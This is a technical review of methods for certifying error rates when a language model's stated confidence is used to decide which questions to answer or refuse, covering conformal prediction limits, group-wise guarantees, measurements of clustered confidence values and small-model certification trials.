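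Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) explain in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that requiring exact coverage for each question, without assumptions about the distribution, also forces prediction sets to be vacuous. At 90% coverage, each option of a four-option question would have to be in the set at least 90% of the time, however low the model's confidence in it.

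*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2019) examines a compromise that requires 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of the questions, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. An easy way to get this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. The misses are then 0.5% of all questions, so even if they all fall in one group of 5%, they are only a tenth of that group. The paper proves that little improvement on this is possible, because a distribution-free method that meets the group requirement can't produce smaller sets, on average, than the best possible rule with 99.5% coverage overall.

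A certificate alone therefore can't support the claim "I am 90% sure of this answer." The operator has to add an assumption, such as that similar questions have similar error rates. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the calibration set can't confirm it for a single question.

### Promises for groups fixed in advance

The impossibility proof relies on a group so small that the calibration set misses it. An operator who names the groups first and collects enough marked answers from each can make a promise for each group. The simplest method is to run a separate certificate in each group and divide delta by the number of groups. With five groups, a 10% target and an overall delta of 0.05, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers, all correct, for a total of 220. A single certificate for everyone needs at least 29, also all correct.

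In return, the operator gets some protection if the mix of questions changes. The overall error rate among answers is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so if each group's rate is at most 10%, the overall rate is too, even if one group suddenly sends most of the questions. The questions within each group still have to resemble those in the calibration set.

For prediction sets, the groups may overlap. Cherian and colleagues build on a method by Gibbs and others that restates 90% coverage for every question as a condition on averages. Each question gets a score of 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, minus 0.9. Coverage is 90% for every question exactly when the average score is zero under every weighting of the questions. No useful method achieves this for all weightings, but the method by Gibbs and others achieves it for a finite list. One weighting might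 give medical questions a weight of 1 and all others 0, and another might do the same for questions from a particular website, so a medical question from that website counts in both. The method uses a regression to set the cut-off according to the groups a question belongs to. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

Cherian and colleagues extend this method to long answers and let the promised probability vary by prompt. Among outputs in a chosen group with a promised probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. This is probably the closest a distribution-free method can get to a probability for the user's own question, but it still describes all outputs in the same group with a similar promised probability.

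*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* applies the idea to accepting and refusing single answers. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and levels of difficulty within each subject. The operator computes a threshold for each group, using delta divided by the number of groups. The system first compares a new question's score with the threshold of its most specific group. If the question fails there, the system tries the next wider group. The system has already accepted many of the easy questions in the narrower groups, so the operator has to calibrate the wider threshold on the remaining questions. The version with the strongest claim uses a separate part of the calibration data for each level of the tree.

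The paper claims that, with probability 1 − delta, error stays at or below alpha in all groups at once. The proof has a gap, because the method picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100, but the proof treats that threshold as the only one tested. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, as described earlier, would close the gap.

The guarantee also covers only the answers accepted *at each threshold*, which may differ from all the answers a group receives. Suppose 20 hard questions fail their own group's threshold but pass the wider group's threshold, where 80 easier questions also pass. If 6 of the hard answers and 2 of the easier ones are wrong, the error rate at the wider group's threshold is 8%, but the rate for these hard questions is 30%. An operator who needs a guarantee for hard questions specifically should refuse to answer those that fail their own group's threshold.

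The paper's experiments on school science questions show a large drop in answer rates for a 10% target:

| Model | One threshold for all | Thresholds by group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% |

These figures come from a version that reuses the same calibration data at every level, and that uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence. They probably overstate how many answers a system must give up to make a promise for each group. Qwen's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, so the system refused many questions it could have answered within the target. Dividing delta among the groups explains only about 11 of the 37 percentage points Qwen lost.

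The science questions had no subject labels, so the groups in that experiment were three bands of the model's own uncertainty score. Answers can also be grouped by stated confidence, with all those marked "95" forming one group.

### Bounds for each stated value

Distribution-free calibration means proving what share of answers is right at each value a score can take. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in 2020 that this is impossible for a score that varies continuously, even with unlimited data. The score must sort questions into a countable number of groups. In the same year, Barber proved a related limit on confidence intervals for the probability of an outcome in a single case. If exact cases never recur, distribution-free intervals have a minimum width that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

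Suppose, for example, that a score has a million equally likely values and the operator has 300 marked answers. In about 96% of calibration sets of that size, no value occurs twice. Answers might be right 80% of the time at every value. Or they might always be right at 80% of the values and always wrong at the other 20%, scattered at random. If no value repeats, the operator can't tell from the data which case holds. An interval for the accuracy at a particular value would have to include 80% in the first case and either 0% or 100% in the second, so it can't be both narrow and reliable. With millions of marked answers, values would start to repeat and the operator could tell the two cases apart, but the values of a truly continuous score never repeat.

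Stated confidence avoids the problem because models use few distinct values. If a model marks 200 calibration answers "95" and 170 are right, the operator can apply the exact binomial limit on both sides, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each. This puts the true accuracy of answers marked "95" between about 79% and 90%. The stated confidence is therefore at least five points too high, and the operator can show users the interval instead.

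If the operator wants ten such intervals all to be correct, each gets a tenth of the failure probability, and this one widens to about 77% to 91%. With more data, such as 850 right out of 1,000, the original interval narrows to about 83% to 87%. But values the model rarely states still have wide intervals. If it wrote "83" only three times and was right each time, the interval runs from 29% to 100%. The operator would do better to merge such values into bands, chosen without looking at which answers were right.

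These bounds tell a user something the certificate doesn't. In the example with 300 questions, the threshold of 90 had an upper limit of 9.5% on its error rate. The 200 accepted answers break down like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 95 | 70 | 5 |
| 90 | 90 | 7 |

For the answers marked exactly 90, the upper limit on the error rate is about 14%, even before any correction for looking at several values. This figure is more relevant than the 9.5% to a user who sees a "90", because answers with higher confidence lower the 9.5% considerably. The contrast would be sharper at a threshold of 85, where 10 of the 50 answers marked exactly 85 are wrong (20%), compared with an observed error of 8.8% among all accepted answers.

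Even so, a bound for answers with a stated confidence of 90 holds only on average over the easy and hard questions that received that number, so the limit on guarantees for single questions still applies.

### Scores that carry little information

Kotte proves that if a score is unrelated to correctness and the base error rate is above the target, the system must refuse every question. This can happen even when the floor is tiny. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B had a base error rate of 10.8%, so its floor for a 10% target is only 0.9%. Its confidence ranked answers barely better than chance. Had that confidence been completely uninformative, the model would have had to refuse every question, even though its error rate was only 0.8 percentage points above the target.

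Most scores are neither useless nor perfect. Mutual information, measured in nats, is how much a score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. In *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) state that if a score carries at most κ nats, a system with a target error rate of α can answer at most a fraction √κ / (1 − 2α) of questions. With κ at 0.1 and a 2% target, the system would have to refuse at least 67% of questions.

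The bound can't be right as stated. If a model is wrong on 1% of questions and the score carries no information, the system can answer every question and still meet the 2% target, yet the formula would require it to refuse them all. The formula holds if exactly half of the model's answers are wrong, but few operators would deploy such a model.

A bound that works for any base error rate above the target follows from standard information theory:

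answer rate ≤ κ / D, where D = α ln(α/μ) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − μ)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different an error rate of α is from one of μ. The proof has three steps:

1. The system decides whether to accept an answer by looking only at the score, so the decision carries at most κ nats about correctness.
2. The information in the decision is a weighted average of two divergences from the base error rate, one for the accepted answers and one for the refused ones. If the accepted answers meet the target, they contribute at least the answer rate times D.
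3. The refused answers can't contribute less than zero, so the answer rate times D is at most κ.

When μ is 22% and α is 10%, D is 0.050 nats. A score that carries 0.01 nats of information about which answers are right therefore limits the answer rate to 20%. Perfect knowledge would carry 0.53 nats, so this score has about 2% of the possible information. If a score carries 0.05 nats or more, the bound allows any answer rate. Below 0.05 nats, the bound limits the answer rate no matter how many questions the operator marks for calibration.

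Marked answers can be used to train a better score, but this leaves fewer for calibration. The gain can be small. Kotte's merged score had a higher AUROC than the best individual score in 23 of 34 cases, but the average gain was only 0.004. In one case with little data, the regression overfitted and the AUROC fell by 0.154. The merged score never qualified for a certificate in a case where every individual score had failed.

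## Measurements of the confidence that models state

A certificate is valid for any score, but it is useful only if the scores take enough different values to give the operator a choice of thresholds, and if the error rate falls as the score rises. In recent measurements, stated confidence often meets both conditions poorly.

### A few round numbers

Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They set the sampling temperature to zero so that each model gave its most likely reply. The accuracy figures below are averages over the three benchmarks.

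| Model | Commonest value (share of reports) | Three commonest values | Distinct values used | Right at the commonest value | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
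| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

The same clustering appears in other experiments. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model stated eight different confidence values in all, and it stated 95 more than half the time. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical confidence reports were 90 or higher.

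A likely cause is that models favour numbers that are common in their training text. When Dai and Wang changed the range to 0–73, between 71% and 83% of reports still fell on multiples of five. With a range of 3–38, between 9% and 21% of reports were clearly outside it. Raising the temperature to 1 made little difference, and 88% of GPT-5.2's reports on MMLU were still multiples of five.

### The limit set by the top value

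A threshold accepts or refuses all answers with the same stated confidence together, so the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all those at the highest value the model uses. Any looser threshold also accepts answers at lower values, so its error rate is a weighted average of the error rates at the values it accepts. This average can be lower than the error rate at the highest value only if answers at some lower value are more accurate than those at the highest.

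Gemini 3.1 Pro is a severe case of this limit. Out of every 100 questions, it marked about 68 answers "100", and about 14 of those were wrong. Any threshold that accepts any answers accepts those 14, so joint error is at least 14%. The error rate among accepted answers is also at least 14%, even if the other 32 answers were all right, so no threshold can meet a 10% target. The target is also out of reach within each benchmark, where wrong answers marked "100" make up 11% of the MMLU questions, 15% of GSM8K and 17% of TruthfulQA. At this base error rate, the minimum share of refusals needed to meet the target is 13.3%, but with this score the system must refuse every question.

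*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports a more extreme case. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence on more than 98% of questions. None of the four models compared got more than 49.4% of the questions right, so about half or more of the answers Gemma marked "100" must have been wrong.

The limit is looser for GPT-5.2, whose most common confidence value isn't its highest. Its wrong answers marked "95" make up about 6% of all questions. A threshold of 95 could meet a 10% target if the model also marked at least 21% of questions above 95 and answered all of those correctly.

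These figures come from samples of benchmark questions, so they give no upper limit on the error rate for a hospital's or a law firm's questions. If 300 calibration questions from the hospital gave the same proportions as Gemini's benchmark results, about 205 answers would be marked "100" and about 43 of those would be wrong. The exact binomial upper limit on the error rate for answers marked "100" would then be 26%.

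### Attempts to break the ties

Dai and Wang recommend asking models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 20. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology. It is calculated by taking the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that have high confidence, converting both to positions on a normal curve, and subtracting the second from the first. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have high confidence, the result is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. They then divide by a second quantity, d′, to get an efficiency ratio. This ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale for all six models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B.

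In experiments on people, d′ measures how well a person does the task itself, so the ratio compares self-knowledge with skill. Dai and Wang's printed formula calculates d′ from confidence as well, which makes their ratio harder to interpret. The new scale seems to spread the reports out. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, roughly the change from choosing evenly among three values to choosing evenly among seven. Neither meta-d′ nor entropy gives the error rate among answers marked "20 out of 20", which the operator would still need to know.

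Making the scale much coarser doesn't help. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9, Qwen3-32B stated a confidence of 8 or 9 for most of its film-review answers.

**Asking several times.** Merdjanovska and colleagues also sampled four replies per question and averaged the stated numbers. Across four text-classification datasets, the share of Qwen3-32B's scores at its five most common values fell from 92% to 45%. Its AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.678, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.691 to 0.705. Averaging gives the operator many more thresholds to choose from but ranks answers only slightly better, and it takes about four times the computation. Asking once for the two best guesses, with a probability for each, gave slightly higher AUROCs than averaging (0.689 and 0.710) with much less computation, but nearly all the tied scores remained.

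Breaking ties by accepting a random half of Gemini's answers marked "100" lowers joint error but leaves the expected error among accepted answers at about 21%. Accepting a random 69% of the answers marked "100", and no others, would lower joint error to 10%, with 47% of all questions answered.

**Token probabilities.** When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate the expected value of the stated confidence. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, its expected value is 8.8. If the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, its expected value is 3.5. The score is then 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5. On the film reviews, this method increased the number of distinct scores from eight to 630.

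With the plain numbers, one threshold refused 23.6% of the answers and gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next refused 39.7% and gave 98.7%. An operator who wanted 98% therefore had to refuse 39.7%. With the expected values, refusing 28.1% was enough. But the expected values raised the average AUROC over the four datasets by only 0.009, and calculating them requires access to token probabilities.

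Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether stated confidence adds information to two other signals. For the reasoning signal, they turn overlapping 30-word stretches of the model's reasoning into vectors and measure how close the text comes, just before its end, to each candidate answer. For the signal they call coverage, a second model proposes candidate answers and a third judges whether the right one is among them. Stated confidence added detectable information to the other two signals in 6 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, answering model and proposing model that they tested, compared with 16 for the reasoning signal and 18 for coverage.

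This comparison may understate the value of stated confidence, which might add more without the coverage signal. The judge appears to use the reference answer, which an operator doesn't have for a new question. The median AUROC of 0.78 for all three signals together is therefore probably higher than an operator could achieve.

### How ties distort the usual measures

ECE depends on how researchers group the stated values, and the grouping matters more when a model states the same two or three values for most answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 95 right, then states 95% confidence in another 100 and gets 90 right. If one group contains both values, average confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, and the ECE is zero. If each value has its own group, confidence and accuracy differ by five points in each group, and the ECE is 0.05.

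Dai and Wang found differences of this size in real data. For the same answers and stated confidences, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. Treating each common value as its own group avoids the problem and also lets the operator calculate bounds for each stated value.

Ties also affect the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots accuracy among accepted answers against the share of answers refused. Many researchers join its points with straight lines, and by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system refuses everything. Gemini's last real point would be 79% accuracy with 32% refused. A straight line from there to the end passes through about 90% accuracy with two-thirds refused, but no threshold can produce that result.

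Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore replaced the lines with steps and recalculated the area under the curve for Qwen3-32B. The area for stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.713, compared with 0.652 for random scores. The area for agreement among four samples, which has even fewer distinct values, fell from 0.808 to 0.683, moving that method from first to last of five. Published rankings of confidence methods can thus depend on how the researchers drew the curve.

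### What the number tracks

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* questions whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. In its experiments, a model answers a question and rates its confidence without being told that a second stage follows. It later sees its answer again and either commits to it or says "I don't know". If the rating is an estimate of correctness, it should predict this later decision about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

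For four models running without extended reasoning, the stated 0–100 confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. Its AUROC for the decision was more than 0.05 higher in six of the seven usable combinations of model and dataset, with a median difference of 0.20. Rescaled token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 and mostly predicted the decision about equally well.

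Noise could explain this difference. If stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model commits whenever its confidence is above some level, then the decision depends on the noise as well as the estimate. Confidence would therefore predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, the paper removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The paper reports the same difference between predicting commitment and predicting correctness in four reasoning models.

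*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In all four models analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This isn't an independent replication, since the two papers share a lead author, two models and a source of questions.

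By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues found that when wrong answers lost points, small Qwen2.5 models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions on which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The correlation between stated confidence and choosing to answer was slightly negative. Small models may not link their stated confidence to the choice to answer, or the link may be undetectable when nearly every stated confidence is close to 100.

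If a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its tendency to answer rather than decline, a threshold on that confidence will largely separate the questions the model would answer from those it would decline, and the system will have to reject many right answers to remove the wrong ones.

### Why reported ranking power varies

The AUROC of stated confidence ranges from close to chance to nearly 0.9:

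| Source | Models | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | Six models | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (averaged) | 0.74–0.88 |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Medical, science and general exams | 0.65–0.76 |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same exams | 0.57–0.69 |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | The same exams | 0.53–0.58 |
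| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text classification (averaged) | 0.66, 0.69 |
| *Reported Confidence in LLMs* | Four models without extended reasoning | Factual questions, MMLU-Pro | 0.51–0.68 |

At least two of the high figures conflict with other numbers in the same paper. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On TruthfulQA, their counts imply that Gemini stated a confidence of 100 for 75% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. A right answer at 100 ranks above 42% of the wrong answers and ties with the other 58%. Ties count half, so it scores 0.42 + 0.29 = 0.71. A right answer below 100 scores at most 0.42. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.64.

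The corresponding maximum is 0.58 on MMLU and 0.63 on GSM8K, for an average of about 0.62. For Qwen3-30B, the average maximum is 0.69, but the reported figure is 0.74. Either the AUROCs or the counts must be wrong. The counts are more believable because other researchers have found similar clustering. The values of 0.8 and above still need independent confirmation.

Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between models. On the same medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.59 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.58. These AUROCs may be higher than a single confidence rating would give, because they summarise several ratings per question, each made after the model had seen its own reasoning. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also found that stated confidence ranked answers better where the model was more accurate, but they had only six cases to compare. AUROC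 also varied with the task, and Claude's was only 0.65 on MMLU-Pro.

Pooling different kinds of questions can raise AUROC even if the model can't rank answers within any one kind. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and always states a confidence of 95, and gets 40 of 100 hard questions right and always states a confidence of 70. The AUROC is 0.5 within each set, but 0.77 for the two together. An operator who receives the same mixture can use the score to refuse the hard questions, but the score doesn't help an operator who receives only hard questions.

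Ghosh and colleagues saw a related effect. The pooled correlation between stated confidence and a score from the model's internal states rose from 0.086 to 0.83 when they calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and task. It rose mostly because some combinations were harder than others. Pooling doesn't explain Dai and Wang's figures if, as they say, they averaged over the datasets.

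Even a correct AUROC gives no bound on errors at a particular confidence threshold. It averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but an operator with a strict target needs to know how many of the answers with the highest stated confidence are wrong.

### Better numbers or a better order

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ConfTuner, ADVICE and LACIE as training methods that improve the calibration of stated confidence. Such training can raise or lower the confidence a model states without changing how its answers rank by confidence.

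Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer but is right 80% of the time, and training teaches it to state 80% instead. Its ECE falls from 0.15 to zero. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improves from 0.1825 to 0.16. But every answer still has the same confidence, so a threshold still can't separate right answers from wrong ones. To show that training makes thresholds work better, researchers have to report either AUROC or the error rate at a fixed answer rate, before and after training.

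Zong and colleagues used prompts, rather than training, to show that calibration and selection can change in opposite directions. They tested models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. In the prompt, they asked for a confidence, set out principles of truthfulness, and offered one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.7.

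With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. Ranking answers by stated confidence and accepting the same share gave a lower error rate, 32.3%, even though the prompt improved the ECE among accepted answers from 0.202 to 0.147. For Llama 3 8B, the prompt reduced the error rate among answers from 57.1% to 51.5% and the ECE from 0.564 to 0.497.

The comparison also shows how much a plain threshold can remove:

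| Model | Base error rate | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 56% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 45% | 57% |

Stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones here, since random refusals would have left the error among answers at the overall error rate. For GPT-5 mini, reducing the error to 32% would have required refusing 31% of the questions with a perfect ranking, and the threshold refused 44%. The questions were hard for all three models, and about a third or more of each model's accepted answers were still wrong.

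## Trials of certified rules on short questions

Shen applied the exact binomial certificate directly to the confidence number that a model writes. The trial covered eleven models from three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion). Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from TruthfulQA. A reply had to consist of a letter and a whole number, such as "B, 90". For each task, Shen calibrated on 200 marked questions, with delta at 0.05, and tested on the rest (1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA). The 22 pairs of model and task produced 25,168 answers, including those used for calibration, all on one laptop.

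Before the trial, Shen noticed that the right option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. With the options shuffled, it scored 24.8%. Without the shuffle, a model that tended to choose the first option could have received a certificate that held only for questions whose right option came first.

Ten of the eleven models gave a readable confidence on more than 99% of questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on only 71.6%. In use, the system would send a person any question for which it could not read the model's confidence.

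### What recalibration changes

The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every pair. Larger models hedged barely more than smaller ones, but they were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that range.

As mentioned earlier, recalibrating with a strictly increasing function can't improve the choice of answers. The proof is short:

1. Let g be such a function, and suppose the system accepts every answer whose recalibrated confidence g(c) is at least t. Let m be the lowest stated confidence among the accepted answers.
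2. Any answer with a stated confidence of m or more has g(c) ≥ g(m) ≥ t, so the system accepts it. It accepts nothing below m, because m is the lowest.
3. The system therefore accepts exactly the answers it would accept with a threshold of m on the original scale, with the same answer rate and the same errors.
4. Conversely, a threshold of g(m) on the new scale reproduces a threshold of m on the old one.

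AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so it doesn't change either.

Shen compared three ways of recalibrating. The simplest, temperature scaling, converts a confidence c to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divides by a number T, and converts the result back. A stated confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, and becomes about 55% when T is 10 and about 51% when T is 100. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so dividing by a T above 1 moves all other confidences towards 50% but never past it.

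This is a serious limit for weak models. If every stated confidence is above 0.5, the average stays above 0.5 at any temperature. A model with accuracy below 0.5 is then overconfident on average by more than 0.5 − accuracy. Its ECE is at least this large, because ECE takes the absolute value of each group's gap before averaging. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE had to stay above 0.276. The best temperature gave 0.283.

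In eight pairs, the best temperature was 100, the upper end of the search range. Shen says all eight came within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum. The reported figures show this for five, but the other three exceed the minimum by 1.5 to 3 points. These larger gaps don't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and then adds a constant, which can push confidence below one half if it is negative. For Gemma 3 1B on science questions, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. But the model got 25.5% of these questions right, about what guessing would achieve. With an AUROC of 0.516, its recalibrated confidence is almost useless for choosing which answers to accept, even though it matches the model's accuracy well.

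Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 pairs and a higher one in six. For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, all three methods raised the ECE, from 0.023 to between 0.028 and 0.033. Shen nevertheless describes Platt scaling and isotonic regression as improving every pair. With 200 marked questions, sampling error can easily be larger than the small improvement possible for a model that is already well calibrated.

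### Three certificates in 22 pairs

With a 20% target for error among answers, three pairs earned a certificate:

| Model and task | Base error rate | Answer rate on test | Error among answers on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% target, none did. The test errors in the table are all below 20%, as certified, but three cases are far too few to test a guarantee that may fail 5% of the time.

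The first two certificates provide little evidence about whether stated confidence is useful. Both models had error rates below 20% when they answered every question, and the certified rule let them answer nearly all of them. A system needs stated confidence only when its base error rate is above the target. This was the case for 19 of the 22 pairs, and using stated confidence led to a certificate in only one of those 19.

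No threshold was certified for Gemma 3 12B, even though its base error rate on science questions was 10.8%, well below the target. If the model used twenty different confidence values, the operator could certify a threshold that accepts every answer only if the model made at most 24 mistakes on 200 calibration questions. A model with a true error rate of 10.8% makes more than 24 mistakes in about a quarter of such calibration sets, so the failure to certify may have been due to chance.

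### Too few questions, or too weak a ranking

The two Qwen2.5-14B rows show how sample size and ranking power each limit what an operator can certify.

If an operator knew that the model's true error rate on science questions was 8.2%, they could promise an error rate of at most 10% without refusing any questions. But a model with that true error rate makes about 16 mistakes on 200 calibration questions. As calculated earlier, the certificate allows only 12, or 8 if the operator chooses among twenty thresholds. The model would make 12 or fewer mistakes in about one calibration set in six, and 8 or fewer in less than one in fifty. If the observed error rate were exactly 8.2%, the operator would need about 800 marked questions to certify a single threshold and about 2,100 to choose among twenty.

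A better ranking of the answers by confidence would also have solved the problem, with the same 200 questions. If all 16 wrong answers had had lower confidence than the 184 right ones, a threshold that kept only the right answers would have had an upper limit of 3.2% on its error rate, even after the correction for twenty thresholds.

On TruthfulQA, the model's base error rate was 21.5%, so a rule that refused only wrong answers could meet a 20% error target by refusing about 2% of questions. The certified rule refused 56%. The test figures imply that about 27% of the refused answers were wrong, compared with 14% of the accepted ones. Stated confidence therefore helped separate wrong answers from right ones, but most of the refused answers were right.

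We can estimate how much of the loss comes from each cause. If the operator knew the true error rates, the system could keep the accepted answers and add a random 61% of the answers it had refused before its error rate reached 20%. It would then refuse about 22% of questions. If instead the ranking were perfect but the operator had only 200 calibration questions, 43 of them answered wrongly, the operator could use twenty thresholds and certify one that kept all 157 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

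| Share of TruthfulQA questions refused | True error rates known | 200 calibration questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 2% | about 12% |
| Stated confidence | about 22% | 56% |

Weak ranking alone adds about 20 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the small sample alone adds about 10, but together they add 54. This is because a score that ranks answers poorly leaves mistakes among the accepted answers, which keeps the true error rate close to the target, and proving that a rate is below a target takes more data when the two are close.

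Ties in stated confidence made the problem worse. The certified threshold fell just above the recalibrated value of a stated 90, so the system refused every answer with a stated confidence of 90 or below.

The certificate probably also depended on a favourable calibration set. In the test set, 43.6% of answers were above the threshold. The same share of the 200 calibration answers would be about 87. For a 20% certificate, at most 10 of those could be wrong, even if the operator had considered no other threshold. At the test error rate of 14.2%, about 12 would be wrong.

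The prompt's wording may also matter. When Shen reworded it for three models, accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by at most four percentage points, and the AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58. Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.629 with the original wording, so the new prompt weakened the ranking that this certificate relies on. Shen gives no certified answer rate for the new wording.

### Science thresholds applied to TruthfulQA

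Shen also took thresholds chosen on science questions for a 20% target and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the target:

| Model | Answer rate | Error among answers | Base error rate on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |

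In four of the five cases, almost every answer passed the threshold. A model can answer most science questions safely, so its science threshold is low, and its stated confidence hardly falls when the questions get harder. The error rate among the answers given was therefore almost the same as the base error rate on the new task. Gemma 3 4B refused most questions, but half of its remaining answers were wrong.

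These failures show that a given stated confidence doesn't mean the same thing on both tasks. The certificates themselves didn't fail, because they don't extend to a different kind of question. Three of the five models had no certificate on science questions.

Fitting a separate temperature for each task helped one model, Gemma 3 12B, whose error among answers fell from 32.6% to 20.9%, though its answer rate also fell, to 34.8%. Llama 3.1 8B still got half of its answers wrong, as expected from its AUROC of 0.519, and Gemma 3 4B answered no questions. Fitting a temperature for TruthfulQA also requires marked TruthfulQA questions, and an operator who has those can try to certify a new threshold on them.

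Knowing the task is not enough to choose a good temperature. In the 14 pairs of model and task where temperature scaling could work, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each pair.

### A threshold of 0.90 without a certificate

Many systems pick a round number as the threshold. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* tests such a rule in its method, Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the facts it needs to answer a question, then writes a claim and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each one. Asked who was US president when the Berlin Wall fell, the model might state the year with confidence 98 and the president with confidence 94. The average is 96, above the threshold of 90, so the model answers using those claims. If the average is below 90, the system abstains.

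The score is therefore the average confidence the model states in its supporting claims. The model never rates its final answer, although it may still abstain at that stage.

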